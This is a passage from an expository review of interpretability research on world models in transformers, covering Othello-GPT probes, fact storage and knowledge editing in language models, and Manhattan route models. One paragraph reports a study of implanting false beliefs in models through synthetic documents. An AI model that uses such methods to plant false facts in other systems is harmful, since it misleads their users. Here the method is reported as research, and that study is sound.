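Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong at every layer, not much better than the 27% for an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer got only 1.7% wrong at the seventh layer, compared with 26% for an untrained network. For the championship version, the best error rate was 9.4%.

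The researchers then edited the network's representation of the board. Suppose a move at F3 is legal for Black only because it would trap a white disc at E3 against a black disc at D3. If the network uses its representation of E3 to predict moves, changing that representation to black should make it assign F3 a low probability. The researchers adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe classified E3 as black. They repeated this at every layer from the fourth to the last, because later layers otherwise tended to restore the representation of a white disc.

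If the edited board had ten legal moves, for example, they took the network's ten most probable moves and counted as errors any illegal moves among them and any legal moves missing from them. Over 1,000 cases, the network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without editing the activations. For another 1,000 edits, which produced boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network cannot have memorized the legal moves for those boards, so this is strong evidence that it computes legal moves from the represented discs.

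Li and colleagues also edited each square in turn to find which ones affected a given prediction. In Othello-GPT, these were almost always the ones that made the move legal. In the championship version, many other squares also affected the prediction, as one would expect if it had learned which moves good players prefer.

However, a network can represent the board without using that representation. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that the board could be decoded even from a single-layer network, but that only deeper networks used it to make predictions.

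### "Mine" and "yours"

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the linear probes had failed because of how the discs were labelled. Their failure had suggested that Othello-GPT stores the board in a complicated, non-linear form. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours").

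| Method | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing the most common state of each square at each move | 61.8% |
| Linear probe for black, white or empty | 75.0% |
| Non-linear probe for black, white or empty | 98.7% |
| Linear probe for mine, yours or empty | 99.6% |

A little algebra explains the difference. Let p be 1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. Let r be 1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc. The disc's colour is then p × r, which is 1 for black and −1 for white.

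Suppose the network represents p and r separately. A linear probe can calculate only a weighted sum, ap + br + k, which would have to be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. A disc is black when (p, r) is (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and the probe's outputs for these two cases add up to 2k. A disc is white when (p, r) is (1, −1) or (−1, 1), and the outputs for these cases also add up to 2k. The first sum would have to be positive and the second negative, so no choice of a, b and k works. A probe with a hidden layer can calculate the product pr, so the earlier non-linear probes were probably calculating the colours from p and r themselves.

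Over a whole game, about half of the squares are empty on average. A probe that finds the empty squares and guesses the colour of every disc would therefore get about 75% right, which matches the accuracy of the linear colour probe.

The new labels made editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues added a fixed direction for "mine" or "yours" at each layer instead of adjusting the activations step by step. This left 0.10 errors per board, compared with 0.12 for the earlier method and 2.72 with no edit. They also found attention heads that used only the current player's moves or only the opponent's. The relative labels suit the task because the network predicts moves for both players and can use the same rule for each.

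A probe can therefore miss information stored in a simple form if the researcher trains it to predict the wrong variable. Nanda and colleagues describe this as a danger of projecting human preconceptions onto a model. They imagine a network that calculates gravity and has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. One could call this a non-linear representation of distance, or a linear representation of squared distance, the quantity in Newton's formula. Probe accuracy alone can't show which description is better. It helps to know what the later layers respond to, and the success of the simple edits suggests that in Othello-GPT they respond to "mine" and "yours".

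### How the network works out the board

A person could work out the board state by replaying the game one move at a time. Othello-GPT has only eight layers, and each step that depends on the previous one needs another layer, so it can't replay a 60-move game this way and has to do much of the work in parallel.

Occupied squares are easy to identify because they never become empty again. A probe could already tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy after the attention heads in the first layer. Disc colours are harder to identify. Nanda and colleagues found a direction for discs that the latest move had flipped, and subtracting it changed the predicted moves roughly as expected, with 0.49 errors per board against 1.69 without the edit. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) traced an example in which attention heads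 combined an earlier version of the board with the latest changes, but did not claim that the network always works this way.

A 2024 analysis found that many individual units follow local rules (described in Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025, *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*). For one unit in an early layer, the rule is that if the latest move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 all belong to the player who just moved. The four squares lie in a line from the edge to the centre, and D4 is always occupied because it is one of the starting squares.

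The rule is often right, but it doesn't check the colours. In the table, Black has just played A4.

| B4, C4, D4 before the move | B4, C4, D4 after the move | The rule's answer |
|---|---|---|
| white, white, black | black, black, black | Right |
| black, white, black | black, white, black | Wrong about C4 |
| white, black, white | black, black, white | Wrong about D4 |

In the second row, Black traps nothing along this line, so A4 must be legal for another reason, such as trapping a white disc at B5 against a black disc at C6. Other units then have to outweigh the mistake about C4. In cases like this, the 2024 analysis found that the network took more layers to reach the right colours. Its authors' best guess was that Othello-GPT uses a bag of heuristics rather than a single procedure for working out the board state, though they could not rule out that it has both.

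Singh and colleagues automated the search for such rules with decision trees, which predicted a unit's activation from at most four successive tests of the board, such as whether a square was empty or whether the latest move had flipped the disc on it. In one of the later layers, the trees accounted for more than 70% of the variation in 913 of 2,048 units. Many of these units detect a pattern that makes a move legal, such as an empty square next to an opponent's disc with one of the player's own discs behind it.

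When the researchers replaced the well-described units with their trees' predictions, the network still predicted legal moves accurately, but its performance dropped sharply when they removed the units altogether. In a more specific test, they chose two patterns for each playable square that would make a move there legal, one along a diagonal and one along a row or column. They ablated the units that the trees linked to one pattern, then compared boards with that pattern to boards with only the other.

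| Effect on the move's probability | Boards with the targeted pattern | Boards with the other pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall, all 60 squares | 0.057 | 0.031 |
| Fell below 1% of its original value, all 60 squares | 5.8% of boards | 1.5% of boards |
| Fell below 1% of its original value, 48 squares outside the middle 4 × 4 | 7.7% of boards | 0.76% of boards |

By the strictest measure, the ablations affected the move about four times as often on boards with the targeted pattern as on boards without it, and about ten times as often for squares outside the middle. This supports the trees' descriptions. But even on boards with the pattern, the move's probability nearly always stayed above 1% of its original value, so the network must have other ways of recognising that the move is legal.

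The "bag of heuristics" description is incomplete. The trees failed to describe more than half of the units in that layer, though some of these may follow rules with more than four conditions. Singh and colleagues also cite, but don't test, a 2025 finding of "flip" circuits, which pass colour changes from one move to the next across the whole board and don't follow local rules.

Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board did. This was true even when they checked only the squares relevant to those moves. Late in the game, most empty squares have discs around them and are more likely to be legal, so simpler rules may be enough to predict legal moves. But editing the network's representation of the board still changed its predictions late in the game, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99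 without an edit. The network seems to use both this representation and some shortcuts.

### Whether heuristics count against a world model

Beckmann and Queloz compare Othello-GPT to a crow that can hear two players calling out their moves but can't see their board. The crow starts calling out moves that are nearly always legal, and the players find that it has laid out two kinds of seeds in a grid that matches their game. It would be natural to conclude that the crow is keeping track of the board, and this would still be right if it placed its seeds by following hundreds of rules of thumb. Freeborn likewise concludes that the network has learned a hidden model of the board and the rules, though it was given neither.

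The second section's definition of a world model supports this view for the state of the board, because it doesn't depend on how the network calculates the state. The probes find both which squares are occupied and who owns the discs, but only ownership counts as learned under this definition, because occupancy can be read directly from the list of moves.

The opposing argument is that a collection of local rules should fail on unusual games. The rule for A4 gives wrong answers, and the network gets the board right only if other rules outweigh it. Training balanced these rules against one another on the games in the training data. A different kind of game might make several rules fail at once, whereas a procedure that replayed every move would get the board right in any game.

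The two arguments are compatible because a network can model the board correctly in most games and fail to in others. Such a model would be local in the sense of the second section. Whether the heuristics matter then depends on where they fail, which may differ between the two steps of the task.

A list of local rules can determine the legal moves from the board exactly. A move is legal if the square is empty and, in some direction, a run of opposing discs is followed by one of the player's own. Counting every direction and every possible length of run gives 960 such patterns for the 60 playable squares. A network that detected all of them would find the legal moves on any board, including those no game can reach, which fits the low error rate on edited boards of that kind. By contrast, no fixed list of ranges covers every number in ordinary addition.

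Rules like the one for A4 can fail when the network works out the board from the moves. The editing experiments don't test this step, because the researchers put the new board into the network themselves. The 0.01% error rate shows that failures are rare in random games, which contain many positions that people would never reach, but it is an average over games like those in training. A more direct test would be to construct games in which several of the known rules fail together and check whether the network gets the board wrong. The sections on Manhattan and planetary orbits describe two other tests, one using detours in the game and the other using new questions about the board.

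It is also hard to say what a less piecemeal method would look like in this network. A computer program might contain one short rule for legal moves, but it would still have to check every square and direction. A transformer has to make many such checks in parallel, so units that look like separate rules might be copies of one rule at different places on the board. Even then, the rule would not automatically work on a larger board, because the network has no tokens for the extra squares.

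### Other networks and other rules

Several kinds of language model can learn Othello. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven, including GPT-2, Llama 2 and Mistral. With the full set of random games, all seven predicted an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. The error rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2% when they had to produce two moves in a row, and the two-move error rate with championship games was at least 21.9%.

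Yuan and Søgaard also looked for a linear map from one model's activations to another's. After this alignment, the average similarity between pairs of models on random games ranged from 73% to 97%. They regard this as stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes and edits. But the aligned models had trained on only 20,000 games, and between 27% and 38% of their predictions on random games were illegal. Models with such poor predictions could resemble each other because they all represent the move number or which squares are occupied. The alignment also doesn't test whether the models use the features they share.

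In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) tested whether one network can handle different rules with the same representation of the board. They trained networks on equal numbers of games from ordinary Othello and a variant. In the closest variant, a move that traps four discs flips only the two at the ends of the line, so the same list of moves can lead to two different boards. The directions that represented discs were nearly the same in both games, and editing the network's representation of the board in one game worked almost as well with a direction found in the other game as with its own.

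Chawla and colleagues traced the network's ability to apply the right game's rules to a small group of components in the fourth and fifth layers, which responded to the squares where the two boards would differ. They steered these components on lists of moves that were legal in both games. Among next moves legal in only one game, the share of probability on ordinary Othello's moves was 0.48 without steering, 0.68 with steering towards ordinary Othello, and 0.01 with steering towards the variant. Steering a different attention head had no effect.

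The network represented a more distant variant differently. In that game, trapped discs disappear, and players can place a disc next to any of their own. After about 12 moves, almost any list of moves that is legal in both games comes from ordinary Othello. On such lists, the network mostly represented the ordinary board. Probes for that board were about 99% accurate, compared with only 67% for the variant's board.

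In another experiment, the rules stayed the same but each token stood for a different square. A single rotation of the activations turned the network's predictions for one version into nearly perfect predictions for the other. After the best rotation, the directions for the discs had a similarity of 0.98. Randomly shuffled directions reached 0.68, because alignment can make even unrelated representations look similar.

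These results show that a network can keep a shared representation of the board separate from at least some of the rules for changing it. A causal model needs separable parts of this kind. But every network had trained on both of its games, so the experiments don't show that an existing representation of the board would help a network learn a new game.

### Detecting illegal moves

Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, asked whether Othello-GPT's activations also reflect the rules. They divided illegal moves into moves onto occupied squares, moves onto empty squares that trap nothing, and moves that would have been legal for the other player. Linear probes could separate legal from illegal moves and tell the three kinds of illegal move apart.

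Cao and colleagues also tried to detect violations without training a probe, by measuring how much the activations changed from one turn to the next. This method ranked a random pair of one legal and one illegal move correctly about 68% of the time, where chance is 50%. Applying it to the features of a sparse autoencoder raised the figure to about 75%.

The total probability that the network gave to illegal next moves rose during the game and reached 7.1% at move 58. The error rate of 0.01% is lower because it counts only the most probable move. Nanda and colleagues had also found that the board could be decoded less accurately late in the game. Both results could arise because the network uses local rules whose mistakes accumulate, or because it switches to shortcuts when the board is nearly full.

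Cao and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether changing the activations would push the network towards illegal moves. So far, their results show only that probes can decode violations. Every game in training was legal, so representing whether a past move had broken the rules would not have helped the network. The tense experiments showed that probes can decode a feature even when representing it has no such benefit.

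## Stored facts and their consequences in language models

Othello-GPT only predicts moves, so researchers can test only whether its internal board representation affects those predictions. A large language model answers many kinds of questions, and one fact can affect the answers to many of them. For example, if Dallas is in Texas, then the capital of Dallas's state is Austin, and Dallas residents vote for the governor of Texas. A model might store the fact that Dallas is in Texas and still get the other two facts wrong.

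### Maps of places and dates

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark ran the Llama 2 models on the names of tens of thousands of places and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude. For unseen places around the world, the best probe accounted for about 91% of the variation in coordinates. Other probes predicted dates, such as when a historical figure died or a film came out, nearly as well.

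Part of the map may come from the probe rather than the model. When Gurnee and Tegmark held out a country from the probe's training data, the probe tended to place its cities in the right direction from the rest but at the wrong distance. They took this as weak evidence that the models represent locations in their own coordinates, and that the probe partly memorises how to convert these into latitude and longitude.

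Li and colleagues object that word counts already contain rough maps. They cite GloVe, a 2014 method that turns words into lists of numbers using counts of which words occur together. Its developers also tried a simple linear projection of the counts, and the results were very close to those of the full method. Counts can contain a map if they vary with location. For example, suppose a railway runs 100 kilometres from west to east, and newspapers mention each town on it together with the eastern terminus once for every kilometre between the town and the western end. A town 30 kilometres from the western end then has a count of 30, so the counts alone give the position of every town on the line.

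Gurnee and Tegmark's probes improved steadily over the first half of the layers, so the network adds something to the word embeddings it starts with. Part of the improvement may come only from combining the tokens of names that span several. Beckmann and Queloz also give a sceptic's reason to expect such maps in any good predictor of text, which is that a model needs internal variables that correlate with whatever produced the text in order to compress it efficiently.

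There is a little evidence that the models use the dates. Gurnee and Tegmark found single neurons that tracked time, and setting one of them to different values shifted the model's prediction of the decade in which a work appeared. But that experiment changed only the answer to a direct question about a date, whereas people also use maps and calendars to work out distances, routes and which of two events came first.

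### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might do this by first identifying the state as Texas, or by using a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

To find out, the researchers trained a substitute for the model's MLPs with 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. They could then graph which features affect which others for a given prompt. In one such graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. The Texas features, together with features for naming a capital, activated features for saying "Austin".

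The graph describes the substitute, so the researchers tested the graph by intervening on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the Texas features hardly changed and the model no longer answered with a capital. They then replaced "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the prompt to find the features for California. When they activated those features on the original prompt and suppressed the Texas features, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

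A memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain that answer. Haiku uses a representation of the state, and the step that finds the capital also works with a different state. When the researchers substituted places that were not US states, some needed a stronger intervention, so this step may work better for states than for other places. The graph also showed a direct path from Dallas to Austin alongside the one through Texas. Haiku therefore uses both paths, and the swap doesn't show how much each contributes to the usual answer.

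The method leaves much of the computation unexplained. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) tested it on a smaller model with 18 layers. They compared predictions on tokens that the model got right with less than 80% confidence. When features replaced all the MLPs, the most likely next token matched the original model's in only half of these cases. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore add error terms, which account for the difference between the features and the real activations but have no interpretation. In one representative graph, 80% of the inputs, weighted by importance, came from features or the words of the prompt, but only 61% of the influence from the prompt to the output bypassed error terms entirely.

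The graphs also take the attention weights as given. When asked to choose the year the Second World War ended, Haiku correctly picks option B, 1945. The graph shows that it copied the letter from the correct option, but not how it recognised that option as correct. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they call their published cases existence proofs. The Dallas experiment is good evidence that a model can use a stored fact in this way, but it doesn't show how often models do.

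### Facts that run in one direction

A model can also learn a fact and fail on a question that reverses it. In *The Reversal Curse*, Lukas Berglund and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies". When new questions kept the order of the training sentences, GPT-3 got 50% right if the name came first and 97% if the description came first. When the questions reversed the order, it got almost none right, and it gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one. GPT-4 had a similar weakness with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time.

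A two-number example shows how this can happen. Let (1, 0) stand for the composer and (0, 1) for the work, and suppose training produces a memory that turns any input (x, y) into (0, x). This memory returns the work when given the composer, but when given the work it returns (0, 0), which stands for neither. To find the composer from the work, the network would need another memory that turns (x, y) into (y, 0), and learning to predict the work after the composer's name doesn't require one.

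The same models can usually answer the reversed question if the original statement is in the prompt. They can therefore draw the inference, but training on the statement does not store the inferred fact. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues (2025) had a model write out such inferences from the training text and added them to the training data. Models trained on the expanded data handled reversals much better.

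Changing how the network learns also helps. LLaDA, a 2025 language model, learns to fill in masked words anywhere in a passage instead of always predicting the next one. In a test on well-known Chinese poems, GPT-4o correctly gave the next line about 83% of the time but the previous line only 34% of the time. LLaDA had weaker forward recall, getting about half of the next lines right, but it did only about six percentage points worse on previous lines. The curse is therefore not a property of neural networks in general.

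### Stored but out of reach

Even in the forward direction, a network may be able to recite a fact but not answer a question about it. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1* (2023), Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained transformers from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. They then trained the networks to answer questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. Networks trained on one biography per person memorised the text but answered fewer than 10% of the test questions correctly. Networks trained on five biographies per person, with different wording and sentence order, answered about 97% correctly.

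Probes suggested why. They could recover a person's employer from the activations at the person's name in networks trained on varied biographies, but not in networks trained on single biographies. A network that always reads a person's birthplace, university and employer in that order can learn to produce the employer from all the text before it, and a short question contains little of that text besides the name.

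A network that can output a fact may not be able to use it in a further step. In a companion paper on knowledge manipulation, Allen-Zhu and Li's networks could output a person's birth month, but they did little better than chance at classifying the month as even or odd unless they output the month first.

Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Owain Evans found a similar gap in larger models, including GPT-4o (*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, 2024). They taught the models invented facts in separate documents, such as who a person's spouse is and which city that spouse was born in. The models learned each fact, but did no better than chance when they had to name the spouse's birthplace without writing down the intermediate step. The models succeeded when both facts appeared in the same document, or when one was a real fact they already knew. The facts about Dallas and Austin are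 both real and often appear together in text, so Haiku's success with them doesn't imply that it could combine any two facts it has learned.

### Changing a fact and following the change

Knowledge editing changes a single fact in a trained model without repeating the training. The best-known method, ROME, comes from Kevin Meng and colleagues' *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). It treats an MLP's weight matrix W as a memory that turns a key k, which stands for the subject, into a value that carries facts about it. To make the memory return a new value v instead, a simplified version of ROME changes the matrix to

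W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk).

Multiplying W′ by k gives Wk + (v − Wk), which is v. For any key q at right angles to k, kᵀq is zero, so the memory returns the same value as before. This makes the edit precise, but it also means the edit has no effect on questions that depend on the fact but use one of these other keys.

Suppose someone edits a model in this way so that Dallas is in California. The table shows what different routes through the model would then produce.

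| Question | Route | Answer by that route | Answer that follows from the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which state is Dallas in? | Dallas to its state | California | California |
| What is the capital of the state containing Dallas? | Dallas to its state, then to the capital | Sacramento | Sacramento |
| What is the capital of the state containing Dallas? | Dallas directly to Austin | Austin | Sacramento |
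| Which large cities are in Texas? | Texas to its cities | Houston, Dallas and others | Houston and others, without Dallas |

It is less clear what should happen to nearby Fort Worth. Fort Worth may be in California too if the border has moved, but it is still in Texas if Dallas itself has moved. An intervention in Pearl's sense would override only the fact about which state Dallas is in, so Fort Worth would stay in Texas. The edit doesn't specify which interpretation applies, so people who test editing methods have to decide which consequences to count.

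*MQuAKE* (2023), by Zexuan Zhong and colleagues, tests whether editing one fact in a language model also changes its answers to questions that link that fact to others. If the British prime minister changes, the answer to "Who is married to the British prime minister?" should change too. After edits with ROME, the language model GPT-J gave over 90% of the edited facts correctly when asked directly, but it answered fewer than 8% of the chained questions correctly. Before the edits, when the old facts were the right ones, it had answered 43% of them correctly. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), by Roi Cohen and colleagues, tested a wider range of consequences. Methods that change a model's weights often failed those tests too, and stating the new fact in the prompt worked better.

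Part of the problem is that a model looks up facts at particular layers. Eden Biran and colleagues (2024) found in *Hopping Too Late* that models usually identify the intermediate entity of a two-step question in early layers and look up the second fact in later ones. Sometimes they identify the entity only after the layers that could have supplied the second fact. When the researchers copied activations from a later layer back into an earlier one, a model could correctly answer up to 66% of the questions it had got wrong. An edit to an early layer can fail for a similar reason if the model identifies the edited subject only after that layer. *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (2024) therefore edits later layers as well, which improved answers to multi-step questions.

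### Finding a fact and choosing where to edit

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to choose which layers to edit. They added noise to the subject's embeddings so that the model no longer gave the right answer, then restored the original activations one location at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. Restoring the middle MLP layers at the last token of the subject had a large effect, and ROME edits a layer in that range.

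Peter Hase and colleagues (2023) tested this reasoning in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* For many facts in GPT-J, they used causal tracing to measure how strongly each layer's activations restored the answer, and found almost no relation between that measure and how well an edit to the layer worked. After they accounted for which layer was edited, the tracing results explained at most about three more percentage points of the variance in edit success. Edits often worked well in layers where restoring activations had little effect.

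The residual stream helps explain why an edit can succeed at a layer other than the one tracing identifies. Suppose the answer depends on a running sum. Layer 6 adds 5 to it, and the other layers add nothing. Tracing will correctly point to layer 6, but adding 4 at layer 3 or layer 12 would raise the total to 9 just as well, provided later layers pass it on. Tracing finds where the model gets its answer, while editing tests where a change can override it. A successful edit at a layer is therefore poor evidence that the model stored the fact there.

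### Newer ways of editing

Recent editing methods do less damage to unrelated facts. *AlphaEdit* (Fang and colleagues, 2025) restricts each change to directions that leave the memory's response to a large sample of other keys unchanged. This helps with many successive edits, but it does not update other associations that should change as a result.

Wanli Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Mirage of Model Editing* that even the direct success of edits has been overstated. Many tests fed the model the correct answer word by word and checked whether it could predict the next word, so a mistake early in an answer did not affect the rest. When models had to produce whole answers, average success was 38.5%, compared with about 97% in earlier reports.

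Training on varied text has worked better than editing weights directly. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Stewart Slocum and colleagues compared several ways of making models accept false facts. They asked questions several steps removed from each fact, challenged the models' answers, and used probes to compare the new facts with ones the models already held. Prompting and direct edits mostly failed these tests. Training on many synthetic documents that took the false fact for granted often succeeded, except when the fact contradicted basic knowledge of the world. This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's result, since the documents present the fact in many forms and often spell out its consequences. Spelling out the consequences also makes the successes harder to interpret, because a model that has read about a consequence doesn't have to derive it.

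### A workspace inside the model?

Global workspace theory, from neuroscience, holds that many specialised processes in the brain work separately, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that they can all read from. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) look for something with a similar function in Anthropic's Claude models, without taking a position on whether the models have experiences. If the models have such a workspace, a single representation of a stored fact in it could serve many different tasks.

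They find candidates with a method they call the Jacobian lens. At each layer, they measure how a small change to the residual stream would change the final layer's activations at the same token and at later ones, then average the results over 1,000 prompts. Combining the average with the model's output weights gives a direction for every token in the vocabulary. Pushing the residual stream along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average, to output "spider" immediately or later.

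The lens averages a direction's effect on a word's score across prompts. If a push along one direction raises the score of "spider" by 1 in one prompt and by 3 in another, the average is 2, and the lens links that direction to the word. If a push along another direction raises the score of "eight" by 3 in one prompt and lowers it by 3 in another, the average is 0, and the lens ignores that direction. The researchers call the combinations of a few directions that the lens links to words the J-space. About 25 of these directions are typically active at once in the middle layers, and the J-space never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in the activations.

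The main intervention swaps the coordinates of two concepts in an activation. If the coordinate is 5 for "spider" and 1 for "ant", the swap makes them 1 and 5 and changes nothing else. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", this changed Claude's answer from 8 to 6, although the prompt names neither animal. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the answer matching the swapped-in concept 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the animals took effect earlier in the network than swapping the numbers, which suggests that the model identifies the animal first and then uses it to get the answer, rather than that the direction for "spider" simply contains some of "8".

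To test whether the J-space matters more than other parts of the activations, the researchers built a probe for each intermediate concept without using the lens. They then split each probe into its J-space part, which made up roughly 10% to 15% of its variance, and the rest.

| What they swapped, over 90 two-step questions | Answers that changed to match |
|---|---|
| The lens directions themselves | 60% |
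| The J-space part of the probe | 61% |
| The rest of the probe | 28% |
| The rest of the probe, with the concept's J-space coordinates held at their original values | 6% |

The lens selects directions by their effect on the output, so we should expect swaps along them to have more effect than their share of the variance suggests. But it selects the "spider" direction because that direction makes the model say "spider", and this doesn't guarantee that a swap will also change the number of legs the model gives.

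As in the grammar experiments, information that can be read from a model's internal representations may not affect its output. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages and, in its internal representations, swapped the name of each passage's language for another. When they swapped Spanish for French, the model said that the Spanish passage was in French, and it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing in Spanish. The lens detected the language's name about equally often in both kinds of task. However, the researchers made these swaps only at the question's tokens, so the model could still have used the language's name at the passage's tokens to continue the text.

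In another experiment, they removed the ten most active J-space directions at every token over a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to output. Removal over the widest range reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero but hardly affected sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions. The researchers call tasks that need the J-space "flexible" and those that don't "automatic". It is not obvious in advance which tasks belong to which group. Accuracy held up on multiple-choice knowledge questions, but performance on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself, fell below that of the unaltered Haiku 4.5. The researchers also suggest that automatic tasks could be defined as those that don't need the J-space, but then the claim that automatic tasks can do without it would be true by definition.

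The most direct test of wide availability applied the same swap to several questions. For example, replacing France with China should change the answers to questions about the country's capital, language and continent. The test covered 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. Swaps produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials (40%), and in 101 (53%) at double strength. They worked best for countries and worst for numbers, and most failures involved concepts that the lens had barely detected before the swap. The model may represent those concepts in a form that the lens misses, since the lens has directions only for single tokens.

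A concept that many parts of a model can access is therefore more useful than one tied to a single answer. But each of these questions relies on a fact already stored in the model. Once "China" is in place, the model can retrieve "Beijing", just as it presumably does when the prompt mentions China. The swap doesn't test whether the model can work out the consequences of something it has just learned, or answer a new kind of question.

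The lens also lists only active concepts, not the relations between them. If it showed both Tom Cruise and Mary Lee Pfeiffer, the list would not show which is the other's mother, which is needed to answer either version of the question in the reversal experiments. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the workspace has further structure that their method can't detect. One way to connect their work with the failures of transfer would be to teach a model two invented facts in separate documents and apply the lens while it answers a question that requires combining them. If the intermediate name never appears, the model has failed to retrieve the first fact. If the name appears and the answer is still wrong, the model has the name available but can't use it to find the second fact.

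## Taxi routes in Manhattan and the missing street map

Researchers can check only a sample of what follows from the facts in a language model, because nobody has a full list. A city's streets are easier to check, because a map shows which turns are possible at every corner and where each one leads. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on routes through Manhattan and tested whether the models had learned the street map.

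### Three kinds of route

The researchers represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example contains an origin, a destination and a list of turns, such as "north, north-east, east", followed by an end marker. The examples don't include the locations of the intersections or a list of which ones are next to each other.

The researchers trained one network on the shortest routes between real taxi pickup and drop-off points. They trained another on "noisy" shortest routes, calculated after adding random delays to the streets to mimic traffic. For the last network, they generated random walks by picking a random street at every corner, and listed each walk's endpoint as its destination.

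All three networks did very well by the usual measures. Between 96% and 99% of their routes for new pairs of origin and destination were valid, and 97% of the shortest-path network's routes were the shortest. Given part of a route, each network's most probable next turn was almost always legal. Linear probes recovered the current intersection with at least 91% accuracy, compared with 10% for an untrained network.

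### Legal moves without a board

Vafa and colleagues use a simple game to show why legal next steps are weak evidence that a model has learned the state of the game. Two players take turns dropping discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows, and the only rule is that nobody may play in a full column. A program could pick one of the seven columns at random on every turn and keep no record of the game. A column can hold any number of discs from 0 to 1,000, so it is full in one out of 1,001 cases. All seven columns have room in (1000/1001)⁷, or 99.3%, of possible positions, and in those positions the program can't make an illegal move.

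Vafa and colleagues prove that a network has recovered the rules completely if it accepts exactly the legal next moves in every position. But the game shows that a program can come very close to this standard with no information about the board.

Manhattan has a similar problem because many intersections allow the same turns. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) counted only 104 different sets of legal turns among 4,516 intersections. A network that correctly predicts every legal next turn may therefore have narrowed its position down only to one of 104 groups, which average 43 intersections each.

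Two corners with the same exits can still differ in which longer sequences of turns are possible from them. A theorem from the 1950s by John Myhill and Anil Nerode implies that in a system with finitely many states, none of them redundant, any two states differ in at least one possible continuation. Vafa and colleagues built two tests on this idea.

### Compression and distinction on four corners

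Suppose three two-way streets join four corners in the shape of a U, with no street across the top.

| Corner | Possible turns |
|---|---|
| A (top left) | South to B |
| B (bottom left) | North to A, east to C |
| C (bottom right) | West to B, north to D |
| D (top right) | South to C |

The compression test uses two routes to the same corner. A driver can reach corner C by going east from B or south from D, and can go west or north from there. Suppose a network accepts both turns after the route from B but only west after the route from D, perhaps because the routes in its training data never doubled back. Every turn it accepts is legal, but it fails the test because it accepts different turns at the same corner depending on the route taken there.

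The distinction test uses routes to different corners. The only legal turn from A or D is south, but "south, east" is possible only from A, and "south, west" only from D. Among continuations of up to three turns, "south, east" is the only shortest one possible from A but not from D. A network that does not distinguish the two corners would accept the same continuations after both, so its recall would be 0. Another network might accept "south, east" and "south, south" after a route to A, and neither after a route to D. Its recall would be 1 because it accepts "south, east" only after the route to A. Its precision would be 0.5 because "south, south" is not possible from A, since no street runs south from B.

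To state this formally, let V(q) be the set of continuations that the map allows from corner q. Let M(r) be the set that the network accepts after route r, which means that it gives each turn a probability above a threshold, normally 0.01. For corners q₁ and q₂, the true boundary contains the continuations that are in V(q₁) but leave V(q₂) only at their last turn. The network's boundary for routes r₁ and r₂ has the same definition, with M(r₁) and M(r₂) in place of V(q₁) and V(q₂). Then

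recall = share of the true boundary that is in M(r₁) but not in M(r₂)

precision = share of the network's boundary that is in V(q₁) but not in V(q₂).

When two routes lead to the same corner, the network's boundary should be empty. The pair scores 1 for compression if the boundary is empty and 0 if it isn't. In the experiment, the routes also had to share a destination, because the destination affects when the network should stop.

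A network needs to do well on both tests. The random program in the column game has perfect compression because it accepts everything, but its recall is 0.

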